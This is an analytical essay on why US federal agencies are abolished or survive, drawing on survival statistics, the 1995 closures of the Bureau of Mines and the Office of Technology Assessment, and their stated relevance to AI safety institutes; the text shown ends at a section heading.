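# Why some government agencies survive hostile administrations, and what this implies for AI safety institutes

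## What it means for a government agency to end

Governments sometimes inherit agencies they do not want. Some agencies outlast their founders by a century, while others vanish within a few years or continue in law after losing most of their staff and money. Political scientists have studied why since the 1970s, mostly using the records of US federal agencies. Their work can now be applied to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Britain and the United States founded the first two in 2023, and the American one has already changed its name twice. Abolition is only one of the threats an agency can face, and what protects it depends on the threat.

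Even abolition takes several forms. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) briefly describes how three science agencies in the US Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and natural resources, faced the same hostile majority in 1995 and met different fates. Republicans had campaigned in 1994 on the Contract with America, a set of promises that included cutting government, and they named the Bureau of Mines, the National Biological Service and the US Geological Survey as targets. Staff of a congressional budget committee estimated that abolishing the Geological Survey would save $3.2 billion over five years and that abolishing the Bureau of Mines would save $872 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government Future Cloudy for USGS, BOM*.

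Of the two agencies, Congress shut the Bureau of Mines, which offered the smaller saving. The new majority denied it an appropriation, the money that most agencies need Congress to grant each year, and dismantled it within three months. More than 1,200 people lost their jobs (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, 2010). Most of the bureau's functions ended with it.

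The Biological Service was only about two years old. Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt had created it by secretarial order, taking biological research functions from seven of the department's bureaus, according to a USGS note on its founding. It disappeared as a separate agency, but its work went on. Fenn recalls in *The Day the Biologists Came to Stay* that almost 1,600 of its employees joined the Geological Survey on October 1, 1996. A notice from the LTER Network, a group of US ecological research sites, called the Service "officially gone", then described its rebirth as a division of the Survey, with its 16 science centers still running.

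The Geological Survey, founded in 1879, kept its name and mission and grew, taking in the biologists and part of the Bureau of Mines' minerals information program. According to an earlier LTER Network (1996) notice, it was expected to start the next fiscal year with 10,700 employees.

Two of these agencies ended and one survived, but the only work the government gave up was part of the mining research. Termination here means the formal end of an agency as an organization, whether or not its functions pass to another body. By that definition, the Bureau of Mines and the Biological Service were both terminated, although for most of the biologists the change amounted to a new employer.

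The second outcome is the usual one. Lewis notes that once Congress has passed a law authorizing an activity, the federal government rarely gives up that authority, so the duties outlive the agency and must move to another body. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining work. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) gives the example of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which Congress abolished in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis, dividing its regulatory duties among three other bodies. The paper also quotes Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, who told Congress in 1996 that most of the Energy Department's programs would continue even if Congress abolished the department, because they were "enduring government responsibilities". O'Leary was defending her own department, but she could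 point to a Congressional Budget Office study of an earlier abolition plan, which had found savings of just $3.5 million, all from removing the secretary's office and staff.

Lewis argues that ending an agency matters even if its functions survive, because structure determines who has influence. An agency's place in the government, the number of political appointees who run it and its closeness to the White House all affect the policy it carries out. A research program that had its own director may have to compete for money and attention once it is moved into a larger body with other priorities.

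### Kaufman's count and its bias

The first well-known attempt to measure how often agencies end was *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), by Herbert Kaufman, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution. He compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Of the 421 organizations he examined, only 27 had ended.

The result fitted what scholars already believed. Herbert Simon and colleagues had argued in 1950 that agencies survive by finding support among legislators and among their clientele, the people and groups who benefit from their work. Building on this, Anthony Downs predicted in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die, because those ties grow stronger with time. Kaufman's short book seemed to provide the numbers to support this view. A reviewer, in Reason's *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, took Kaufman to have answered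 yes to the question in the title.

Kaufman himself called the work a pilot investigation and, as Boin and colleagues point out, readily admitted that his selection favored continuity. The figure has several separate problems, all of which bias it in the same direction.

The first is the denominator. Twenty-seven out of 421 looks like a death rate of 6 percent in half a century. But the 421 pools the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973, and an agency that appears only in the later group was alive by construction. Measured against the agencies that existed in 1923, Kaufman's deaths come to 15 percent, the figure that Boin and colleagues give. (Later summaries have added to the confusion. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, puts the rate at 27 percent, apparently by reading the number of deaths as a percentage.)

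Two snapshots also miss agencies that were created and closed between them. An agency founded in 1934 and closed in 1944, for example, appears in neither list. There were many such agencies. Boin and colleagues studied 63 organizations that the federal government created between 1933 and 1936, during the New Deal, and found that roughly half lasted 12 years or less. Leaving out these short-lived agencies makes agencies look more durable than they were.

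Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, such as Agriculture or the Interior, and left out independent commissions and boards. Lewis cites earlier work suggesting that agencies inside a department have a friendlier environment than independent ones. Many of the 1923 agencies performed core state functions, which governments have less reason to drop than the tasks they took on later in the century.

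Lewis avoided the snapshot problem by following agencies from their creation, starting in 1946, and found that more than half had ended by 1997. This overturns the belief that agencies almost never end, though the two studies' results differ partly because they use different definitions of an end.

### How the definition changes the count

*Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?* (Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues) reports that Kaufman considered an agency dead only when the boundary around its group of people had disappeared. Lewis used a looser rule, under which an agency had ended if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had all changed. He did not count agencies that only took a new name or moved whole into a larger body.

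The number of agency deaths depends heavily on whether a succession, in which one organization replaces another, counts as a death. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood's study of the US federal bureaucracy, which Glor reanalyzed, recorded 2,245 organizational changes between 1933 and 1982. Of these, 314 (14 percent) were outright terminations and another 1,100 were successions. Counting successions as deaths raises the total to 1,414 (63 percent), four and a half times as many. Both percentages are shares of recorded changes, so neither gives the chance that a particular agency will end.

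*Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) traces the disagreement to the questions researchers want to answer. Those who study political control treat every restructuring as an act by politicians, and some of them count even a change of name as a termination. Those who study how institutions adapt count an end only when the organization ceases to exist in any form, and treat other changes as part of its continuing existence. Each approach has a rationale, but results based on different definitions can't be combined across studies. One rule in the literature counts a merger as the end of both organizations and the start of a new one. Applied literally to the Interior Department, that rule would mean the Geological Survey ended in October 1996, when a merger added 1,600 people to it.

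Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Glor's tables show that 336 Irish government agencies were created and 228 terminated from 1922 to 2009, while only 22 of 140 West German and later German federal agencies were terminated from 1949 to 2006. The Irish figure includes mergers, splits and transfers to local government. The German researchers looked for agencies that had disappeared from a directory, changed name and address at the same time, or been privatized. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in how the two states treat their agencies, but these numbers are not enough to determine how much.

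The US AI body, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, has already ended twice under the broadest definition. Under Lewis's definition, a new name alone would not count as an ending, so the answer depends on whether its place in government and its functions also changed.

### The steps by which a government can end an agency

In the United States, an agency's origin largely determines who can close it. A statutory agency rests on an act of Congress, which needs a majority in both the House and the Senate and then the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Repealing the act takes the same steps. An agency that a president created by executive order, or a department head by a departmental order, has no such protection, because a successor can usually revoke the order alone. Lewis adds a second advantage of a statute: the agency can cultivate allies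 on the congressional committees that write its legislation and its budget. (Presidents have not always needed a new act to reorganize statutory agencies. At various times until the mid-1980s, Congress lent them the power to do so by submitting plans that it could reject.)

Journalists had noticed the value of a statute to an agency well before the statistical studies appeared. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976), published while Jimmy Carter was promising to cut 1,900 federal agencies to 200, described one agency that should have been easy to close. Congress had set up the Federal Energy Administration as a temporary agency after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, with an expiry date of June 30, 1976. By then Congress had passed a series of energy laws for the agency to administer, covering oil price controls, car efficiency standards and an emergency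 oil reserve, among other things. Officials could justify keeping the agency by pointing to the programs they were required to run, many of which they had advocated themselves. Congress extended its life by 18 months, less than half of what the agency had wanted. In 1977 the agency ended, but its duties continued in the new Department of Energy, which O'Leary would later defend on much the same grounds.

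An act of Congress stops a president from closing an agency alone, but it is much weaker protection against Congress, which can withhold the agency's money. An authorization sets up or permits an activity but does not necessarily fund it. The money comes from an appropriation, which usually lasts one year. A permanent statute stays in force unless a majority votes to change it, while funding stops unless a majority votes to renew it. In practice, Congress often passes stopgap laws that continue the previous year's funding, and it regularly funds programs whose authorization has expired. Still, the annual budget is the easier route for a hostile majority, and Republicans used it against the Bureau of Mines.

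Congress can also rescind, or take back, money it has already granted. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel funds sends Congress a request and may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. The act limits debate in the Senate, so a simple majority can pass the cancellation. If Congress does not agree in time, the administration must release the funds.

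Finally, an administration can withhold the money without Congress's agreement, which lawyers call impoundment. The 1974 act was meant to prevent this, and Congress's auditors can sue to enforce it. But lawsuits take time, and many appropriations expire on September 30, the end of the fiscal year, so a long enough delay can cancel the funding without a vote in Congress.

Most of these steps apply to systems in which the president and Congress can disagree. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government stays in office only while a majority in the elected chamber supports it, or at least while no majority will vote it out. When it has a majority, ministers who want to close an agency can normally pass the repeal and the budget too. Repealing a founding statute still takes parliamentary time, forces a public debate, and gives the upper house and the government's own backbenchers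 a chance to object, but no rival branch of government has a veto. Ministers can generally close a body without legislation if they set it up that way.

### Hollowing out and insulation

An administration that cannot close an agency, or does not want a fight over closing it, may be able to disable it by hollowing it out. This means removing the agency's staff, money, leadership or output while it still exists in law. Officials can leave the top post vacant, freeze hiring, dismiss specialists or stop publishing reports. Each step requires fewer votes than repealing the law that established the agency, and some require no vote.

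Statistics on agency survival capture almost none of this. Carpenter and Lewis chose to study termination partly because it "can be cleanly observed". The disputes over definition suggest that this was optimistic, but an abolition is at least dated in an official record, unlike a gradual loss of staff. Lewis's data come from the *United States Government Manual*, the official handbook of federal agencies, and Glor explicitly counts an organization that shrinks but keeps its name and registration as the same organization. If Congress had left the Bureau of Mines with a director and a tenth of its budget in 1995, these studies would probably count it as a survivor.

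Politicians who expect to lose power can try to prevent both outcomes by insulating an agency, which means giving it legal or structural features that limit what a later government can do to it. Boin and colleagues list the features that Lewis found were associated with longer survival: a place outside the existing departments, leaders who serve fixed terms, and limits on how many appointees may come from one party. Other features include funding that does not depend on annual appropriations. Each feature blocks only some of the steps a government can take against an agency. A fixed term makes it harder to replace a commissioner, but it does not fund the commissioner's staff. Independent funding removes the threat of a missing appropriation, but a new director can decline to use the money.

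Boin and colleagues observe that insulation would also take some control over government away from voters if founders could design an agency that no later majority could change. Their evidence from the New Deal suggests that founders have less power than that, because although design features affected how long agencies lasted, the effects changed as the agencies aged.

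## What statistics show about when US agencies are abolished

To learn why agencies end, researchers compare the agencies that ended in each year on record with those that could have ended that year but did not. Medical researchers use the same method, called survival analysis, to study how long patients live after a treatment. Political scientists have applied it to US federal agencies since about 2000. They have found fairly consistently that agencies founded by statute last longer than those founded by an order, and that the risk of ending peaks some time after the founding. The evidence on the effect of political turnover is more mixed, and researchers disagree about how far founders can design an agency to last.

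### Hazard rates and the Cox model

The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that an agency ends in a given period, provided it has lasted until then. If 100 agencies last five years and four end within the next year, the hazard rate at age five is 4 percent a year. The calculation excludes agencies that closed before age five, because they were no longer at risk.

Statisticians call an agency right-censored if it is still open when the data end. For example, an agency founded in 1990 and still open at the end of 1997 has lasted at least seven years, but its total lifespan is unknown. Excluding such agencies would remove many of the most durable ones, and treating 1997 as their end would understate how long they last. Survival analysis instead counts each one as at risk of abolition in every year through 1997, then drops it from the calculation.

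The Cox model, the standard tool in this research, links the hazard rate to an agency's features and circumstances:

h(t) = h0(t) × exp(b1x1 + b2x2 + …)

Here t is the agency's age, and h0(t) is the baseline hazard, the risk at each age for an agency whose x values are all zero. The method requires no assumption about how the baseline changes with age. Each x is a feature, often coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. The hazard ratio, e^b, is the factor by which the feature multiplies the hazard.

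Lewis estimated a coefficient of 0.52 for an "unfriendly" president, meaning one from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The hazard ratio is exp(0.52), or about 1.68, so such a president raises the hazard by about two-thirds. A risk of 4 percent a year would become about 6.7 percent. A negative coefficient lowers the risk, and the hazard ratios of different features multiply. The basic model assumes that a feature's hazard ratio stays the same as an agency ages, an assumption that later failed for agencies founded in the New Deal.

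### Lewis's estimates

Lewis used the *United States Government Manual* to identify 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He recorded each agency year by year, for a total of 6,550 observations, so that the analysis could account for changes in circumstances such as the president's party. He counted an agency as new if it had a new name and different functions from any earlier one. To identify terminations, he started with the *Manual*'s list of agencies ended since 1933 and applied his own definition, which excludes mere changes of name. The data leave out advisory bodies, offices too small for the *Manual*, and educational and research agencies such as the National Institute of Mental Health. The exclusion of research agencies is a reason for caution in applying the results to AI safety institutes.

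Lewis's main hypothesis was that political turnover puts agencies at risk, because politicians who lost the fight over an agency's creation get another chance when they gain power. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, for instance, his agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and moved its functions to two other agencies. The bureau had annoyed members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices, and Southern conservatives had objected to how a survey it did in Mississippi treated race. Lewis argues that politicians judge even an agency's failures along party lines. After a lending scandal at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation in the early 1950s, both parties agreed that the agency had a problem, but Democrats wanted to reorganize it and Republicans wanted to abolish it.

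The table gives the main results of Lewis's first model. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated here from his coefficients and standard errors.

| Feature | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly president | 0.52 | 1.68 | 1.21 to 2.35 |
| Unfriendly House majority | 0.26 | 1.30 | 0.93 to 1.81 |
| Unified government | 0.67 | 1.95 | 1.43 to 2.67 |
| Creation by statute | −0.73 | 0.48 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
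| War | 0.96 | 2.61 | 1.91 to 3.57 |
| Temporary by design | 1.30 | 3.67 | 1.92 to 7.01 |
| Separate line in the budget | −0.14 | 0.87 | 0.67 to 1.12 |

Lewis reports that an unfriendly president raised an agency's hazard of abolition by about 67 percent. Unified government, in which one party holds both the presidency and Congress, roughly doubled it. Under divided government, an agency is more likely to have a defender in at least one branch. A hostile House majority had no clear effect by itself. Lewis also tried replacing party labels with scores that place politicians on a left-right scale. A large change in the president's position since the agency's founding raised the hazard by 46 percent compared with a small change. The same comparison for the House gave only 4 percent.

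At any given time, agencies created by statute were roughly half as likely to be abolished as other agencies, whereas Kaufman had found no difference. Some of this advantage may come from selection. An agency needs broad support to get through Congress, and the same support could help it survive later even if the statute itself did nothing. The statistics cannot separate the effect of the statute from the effect of that support.

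Agencies' hazard of being abolished was about two and a half times as high in wartime. Lewis explains that Congress has given presidents more freedom to rearrange the government during wars. But 11 of the 16 war years in his data are from the Vietnam War, which he dates from 1965 to 1975, so the estimate could reflect something else about that decade.

Having a separate budget line, which was meant to measure an agency's size, had no clear effect on its risk of abolition. The size of its first budget had no clear effect either, though that figure was available for only 247 agencies. Kuipers and colleagues studied 142 independent federal agencies up to 2011 and found that the quarter with the smallest budgets faced a higher risk. Neither study tested whether agencies that raise their own money are safer. A separate budget line doesn't show this, because an agency that has one can still depend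 on Congress for all its money.

### Two figures that need correcting

Lewis reports that 62 percent of the agencies had ended by the end of 1997, but he counts 251 terminations among 426 agencies, which is 59 percent. His conclusion that more than half had ended holds either way, but later papers have repeated the implied survival rate of about 40 percent. In the revised data that Carpenter and Lewis used two years later, 227 of 398 agencies had ended, or 57 percent.

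The other, more important problem is that one of Lewis's reported effects doesn't match his printed coefficients. His second model adds a term for complete turnover, in which the party that controlled both branches when the agency began has lost both to the other party. He reports that complete turnover raises the hazard by 236 percent. The coefficients are −0.14 for an unfriendly House majority, 0.41 for an unfriendly president, 0.56 for unified government and 0.75 for the combination of all three. They sum to 1.58, which means a hazard nearly five times as high, an increase of about 385 percent.

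Lewis does not show his calculation. Converted separately, the last three coefficients give increases of 51, 75 and 112 percent, which add up to 238. He may have added these percentages, although the model multiplies the effects. His figure of "over 260%" for the first year of a new administration roughly fits the same method, with another 22 points added for the new administration.

Even the corrected figure is easy to misread. The sum of 1.58 compares the agency with one that has a friendly president and a friendly House under divided government. An agency founded under unified government would not normally be in that position, because the government is usually unified when one party holds both the presidency and the House. Most readers probably have in mind a change from unified control by the founders' party to unified control by the other party. The effect of unified government is present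 both before and after that change, so it cancels out. The other three coefficients sum to 1.02, so the change multiplies the hazard by about 2.8.

Lewis also estimates that an agency founded under one party's unified government and working under the other's was about 20 percent less likely to survive 10 years, and 25 percent less likely to survive 30.

### Why the risk might rise before it falls

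Downs predicted that bureaus become safer with age, which implies that the risk of abolition is highest at the start. Theories of agency design can imply the opposite. If founders protect a new agency as well as they can, it should be safest at first and lose protection as their coalition breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis proposed that the risk rises and then falls because of how politicians learn about an agency they have created.

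In the model, a politician creates an agency without knowing how well it will perform. The agency can fail at its task or defect, meaning it acts against the politician's wishes. The politician knows how often the average agency fails or defects, but has to learn this agency's rates from experience. Evidence is sparse because good work rarely makes the news, so the politician learns mainly from occasional scandals and complaints.

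Carpenter and Lewis model agency failures and defections as Poisson processes, the standard description of rare events that occur at random times but at a constant average rate. If an agency fails at rate f, the chance of exactly k failures in a period of length d is e^(−fd)(fd)^k / k!. Defections follow the same formula with their own rate. Each event does the politician a random amount of harm.

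The politician keeps a running total of these losses, Z(t), and compares it with what an average agency would have cost by the same age. If the average agency costs m per year, the score is, apart from a constant starting value:

S(t) = Z(t) − mt

The score drifts down in quiet years and jumps up after each scandal. The politician's best policy is to close the agency the first time the score reaches a fixed threshold. That threshold is higher than the cost of closing the agency because closure is practically irreversible, so it is worth waiting a little longer for more evidence.

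Suppose the average agency costs one unit a year, and an agency is abolished when its score reaches five. A scandal costing five units would be enough to abolish a new agency. After four quiet years, the agency's score would be −4, so it would take a scandal costing nine units.

The predicted hazard is therefore low at first, because few agencies have had time to build up enough bad news. It rises as the worst agencies reach the barrier. Then it falls, because the agencies that remain are increasingly the good ones, whose scores tend to drift further from the barrier and in some cases never reach it.

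The model also predicts that anything that makes closure harder or more expensive will protect agencies, because it raises the barrier. Closing an agency costs money in the short run, since the government may have to pay severance, move programs elsewhere and offer legislators spending in exchange for their votes. Carpenter and Lewis therefore expected fewer terminations when the budget deficit is large, although politicians usually justify abolishing agencies as saving money. Divided government should also protect agencies, because it makes agreement harder to reach.

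### What the tests found

To test the predictions, Carpenter and Lewis excluded agencies that were meant to be temporary and fitted several kinds of model. In one of these, the log-logistic model, the hazard of abolition can either decline steadily or rise and then fall, depending on a single parameter. Values below 1 mean that it rises and then falls. They estimated the parameter at 0.74, with a standard error of 0.05, which is strong evidence against a steady decline.

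They also estimated the risk at each year of age separately, because a model that allows only two shapes cannot show a third. These estimates give weaker evidence for an early rise. The risk was higher in year five than in year one, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two risks were equal. The evidence for a later fall is better, since the risk was clearly lower in years 9, 10, 13, 14 and 16 than in year five. But the decline is far from smooth, as the estimate for year 19 is as high as the one for year two.

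The timing of the peak is also uncertain. Carpenter and Lewis put it at five years in their abstract and at 12 in their conclusion, and the curves from their fitted models peak between the two.

Kuipers and colleagues found a similar pattern among the independent agencies they studied. Between an agency's third and ninth birthdays, the risk was more than three times as high as before that period and about four times as high as after it. They chose the cutoffs that best fitted the data, which probably exaggerates the contrast, and some of the same agencies appear in both studies. Still, the two studies together make it likely that the risk peaks after the first few years.

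Whether learning is the reason is less clear. The hazard might be low at first because the founders are still in office. Carpenter and Lewis tried to rule this out by controlling for changes of party, but those controls miss handovers between presidents of the same party. Kuipers and colleagues found that young agencies were especially vulnerable once the president who created them had left. Carpenter and Lewis also concede that a version of the design theory could produce the same curve, if an agency's original coalition weakens before the agency has won new allies. They did not test the model's most distinctive prediction, that terminations should follow soon after visible failures.

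The result for deficits is fragile. In the main Cox model, a budget balance about $100 billion better (in 1995 dollars) raised the hazard of abolition by around half. But a government with money to spend may create large new agencies that absorb existing ones. The creation of the Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, ended four other law enforcement bodies. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies, the effect shrank to about a quarter of its original size. It was no longer statistically significant in the Cox model, and its significance was borderline in the other two models.

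Unified government raised an agency's risk of abolition at any given time by over 60 percent, a somewhat smaller increase than in the earlier study. This result depended on measuring politics by party, because the estimate based on left-right scores was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

The effect of legal origin was the most robust. Carpenter and Lewis separated agencies created by presidential executive order from those created by a department head's order. Agencies created by statute had about a third of the hazard of abolition faced by those created by executive order, and agencies created by departmental order had about two-thirds.

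### The challenge from the New Deal agencies

Boin and colleagues tested whether an agency's initial design determines how long it lasts, using the 63 organizations of Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Roosevelt created them all during the same economic crisis, while his party controlled Congress, so differences in how long they lasted are less likely to reflect differences in the politics of their founding.

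By 2007, 16 of the 63 agencies still existed. Of the 47 that had ended, 83 percent did so while Roosevelt's party, the Democrats, held both the presidency and Congress. Ronald Reagan's administration, which had promised to cut bureaucracy, did not abolish any. Some of the agencies that ended had finished their work. The eight relief organizations, set up to deal with poverty and unemployment in the Depression, lasted eight years on average, compared with 31 for the rest.

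Kuipers and colleagues similarly report that 60 percent of independent agency terminations came under a president of the same party as the founder. This does not necessarily contradict Lewis, because a share of terminations is different from a rate. The president was friendly in 54 percent of the yearly observations in his data, so even if an unfriendly president raises the hazard of termination by 67 percent, about four in ten terminations would still happen under a friendly one. Agencies are at greater risk under hostile presidents, but they can also end because their job is done or because their own side wants to reorganize.

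More surprisingly, Boin and colleagues found that the effects of several design features reversed as agencies aged, whereas the basic Cox model assumes that effects are constant. In their fuller model, the log of the hazard ratio for an agency run by a board or commission, instead of a single administrator, is 3.447 − 1.851 × ln(t). At age two, that makes the hazard almost nine times as high as for other agencies. The difference disappears at about six and a half years, and by age 20 the hazard is only about an eighth as high. Independence from any larger organization also raised the hazard at first and lowered it later, with the change at about five and a half years. So the features that are supposed to protect an agency from politicians made it more vulnerable when it was young.

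With only 63 agencies, the size of these effects is very uncertain. The findings on distance from the president also depend on how distance is measured. On a five-point scale, greater distance raised the risk of abolition at first and lowered it after about four years. With a simpler coding of the same information, greater distance lowered the risk for about 14 years and raised it after that. Boin and colleagues prefer the simpler coding on statistical grounds, but the evidence for either pattern is weak because the two codings give opposite results.

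They also found no significant effect of creation by law, which might look like a refutation of Lewis. It is not much of one. Their coefficients still put agencies created by law at roughly 65 to 70 percent of the hazard of agencies created by order, and only eight of the agencies were created by order. An effect as large as Lewis's could easily go undetected in a group that small. Kuipers and colleagues ranked legal origins on a four-step scale from an act of Congress down to a departmental order, and found that each step down raised the hazard by about half. (They overlook this in their text, which describes only small budgets and expiry dates as significant among the control variables, but the effect is clear in all six of their models.)

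### The dispute over coding

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as an ending. Boin and colleagues argue that Lewis's rules may make agencies look less durable than they are. For example, the National Archives, founded in 1934, became the National Archives and Records Service in 1949. Lewis counts the Service as a new agency because it had a new name, a new place in the government and additional duties. Boin and colleagues count it as the same agency because it kept its leader, building and staff. Their own rule is stricter about mergers and splits, all of which it counts as terminations.

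How many reorganizations a study counts as terminations affects both the number of terminations and their estimated causes. New presidents and wartime presidents reorganize the government. If a study counts many reorganizations as terminations, its coefficients for turnover and war will partly measure how often presidents rearrange agencies, which harms the agencies' work less than closing them. No one has published a comparison that runs the same model on the same agencies under both sets of counting rules, so the size of this effect is hard to know.

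Carpenter and Lewis chose not to count agencies that budget cuts had hollowed out. They argued that such cases are rare, that deep cuts often lead to formal termination anyway, and that the process would look much the same in a model. They gave no data to show that such cases are rare. If they are not, a feature that lowers the hazard of termination might do little for an agency whose opponents are content to hollow it out without closing it.

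### Design or adaptation

Boin and colleagues concluded that no combination of design features can guarantee an agency's survival, and that founders should instead give it enough flexibility to adapt. Their results do show that design leaves much unexplained, since some well-protected New Deal agencies ended early while others with little protection became permanent. But they had not measured adaptation, so their study could not show that it explains the difference. In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues point out that public administration scholars had assumed that adaptation matters without testing it.

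Kuipers and colleagues, a team that included two of the New Deal researchers, ran such a test. They used each year's *Government Manual* to count the purposes that agencies added to or removed from their stated missions. Neither kind of change had a significant effect on survival, but the number of other independent agencies did. The hazard fell as that number grew to 64, then rose, which the team attributed to competition for money and political support. *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (2018), which used the same population of 142 agencies, also found that the number of agencies mattered.

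This is evidence against only the strongest version of the idea that agencies survive by reinventing themselves. Official mission statements rarely change, and an agency can adapt a great deal without rewriting its own, for example by changing its methods, dropping an unpopular project or finding new allies in Congress. Kuipers and colleagues acknowledge that a series of small changes might work better than a new mission, and that the timing of a change, such as just before a new president takes office, might matter more than the number of changes.

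## The Office of Technology Assessment, abolished in 1995

A founding statute is more consistently linked to a US agency's long life than any other feature researchers have tested. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, had a statute, a board split evenly between the parties, and defenders in both. Congress still closed it in 1995, after 23 years, in the same round of cuts that ended the Bureau of Mines.

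The office grew out of a complaint that Congress had far fewer scientists to call on than the president did. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes Representative Chuck Mosher telling the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". That year a Democratic Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act and a Republican president, Richard Nixon, signed it. Some members objected even then that Congress's existing research agencies could do the work for less.

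The act put the office under a board of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could end the term early. The office's reports set out policy options and their likely effects without recommending one.

The choice of topics was less evenly balanced between the parties than the board was. The office could start a study at the request of a committee chair or the board, or on the director's initiative after consulting the board. Committee chairs come from the majority party, and Democrats controlled the House for the office's first 22 years, so the senior Republican on a House committee had to request a study through the Democratic chair. But Vic Fazio, the California Democrat who led its defense in the House, wrote in the Congressional Record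 (1995) that 85 percent of the office's 21 major reports in 1994 had bipartisan requests.

By 1995 the office had produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, on subjects including energy, medicine, space and farming. It had a budget of about $22 million and 143 full-time employees, the most that Congress allowed. Other counts, which probably include temporary staff and contractors, give about 190. About 5,000 specialists from industry, universities and elsewhere contributed to its work each year.

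### The decision to close it

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994. In March 1995, Senator Connie Mack of Florida, who chaired the subcommittee on Congress's own budget, announced a plan to end the office's funding, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) bulletin *On the Edge* (1995). Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion legislative budget, AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995) reported. In June, Ron Packard, a California Republican who chaired the matching House subcommittee, brought a bill to the floor that included no money for the office.

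The House came close to saving it. Amo Houghton, the New York Republican who chaired the office's board, proposed cutting its budget to $15 million and moving it into the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library of Congress. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) describes what followed. The House adopted Houghton's version of the rescue by 228 to 201, then rejected the rescue itself by 213 to 214. Democrats accused Republican leaders of ignoring two of their members who were still trying to vote. After an uproar, the leaders agreed to void the result, and the next day the rescue passed by 220 to 204. About 30 Republicans voted for it, although Packard had just told them that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed it, according to the Congressional Record. (The Congressional Research Service's history states that the plan failed, but the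 roll call shows that it passed.)

The Senate rejected a similar plan in July by 54 to 45 (AIP, *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee*, 1995). Negotiators from the two chambers then adopted the Senate's position. After that, members could only accept or reject the whole legislative budget, and few would reject it over one small office.

Divided government tended to protect agencies in the statistical studies, but it did not protect this one. AIP predicted that President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, would not confront Congress over how it ran itself. Clinton vetoed Congress's budget bill in October, but only because Congress had finished its own budget before those of other agencies. He signed an identical bill in November. The office had already closed at the end of September.

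### Cost, duplication and delay

Packard's main argument was that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. In the floor debate (printed in full in the Congressional Record), he conceded that the office had done a good job but said that the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office (GAO, Congress's auditors) or the National Academy of Sciences could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, replied that GAO employed accountants, that the Research Service was busy answering members' questions, and that both also faced cuts.

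The Senate Appropriations Committee voted to close the office but undercut the argument that it duplicated other agencies' work. In its report on the bill, the committee opposed moving the office's duties to the Research Service, because the two agencies worked so differently that a merger would harm the Service. If their work had overlapped, combining them should have been easy. Members had said that other agencies would take over the essential work, but they gave those agencies no money for it, and the final bill took back the $15 million that the House had added to the Research Service's budget.

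The complaint about speed had more substance. A full assessment usually took 18 months to two years, and Congress sometimes acted before it arrived. But the office also offered faster help, such as briefings and testimony. In September 1994, Mike Oxley, a Republican subcommittee chairman, asked it what it would cost telephone companies to make their new networks open to legal wiretaps, and he had preliminary results by the following June. Packard also complained that the office had refused to study the superconducting super collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that Congress had abandoned after spending billions on it.

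Packard argued that a Congress serious about the deficit should cut its own spending first. Fazio countered that one study of the Social Security Administration's computers had saved $368 million, and that warnings about a synthetic fuels program had saved $60 billion. Fazio was defending the office, and his estimates credited it with decisions that many people had influenced. Still, the amount at stake was small. Houghton's plan would have saved about $7 million a year, and closing the office saved only $15 million more.

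### A statute without money

Congress never repealed the 1972 act that authorized the office. The 1995 spending law provided for the office's "orderly closure", including severance pay and the disposal of its property, but left in place the act's sections on the office's duties, powers and board. The U.S. Code still printed the act in 2015, with a note on the office's termination.

The act did not guarantee the office any money, so its opponents could close it through the annual budget, as they did the Bureau of Mines. USAID, the US foreign aid agency, also later closed with its statute still in force, though not through the annual budget.

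An agency is easier to revive if its statute remains in place without funding. The Congressional Research Service concluded that Congress might be able to restart the office just by funding it, though members would then have to appoint a new board, which would hire a director. It suggested that Congress also state its intention clearly, since the 1995 law refers to the office's "abolition". Congress has revived another agency this way: the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small body that advises agencies on their procedures, was defunded in 1995 and brought back in 2009 with an appropriation of $1.5 million.

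### Why Congress chose this office

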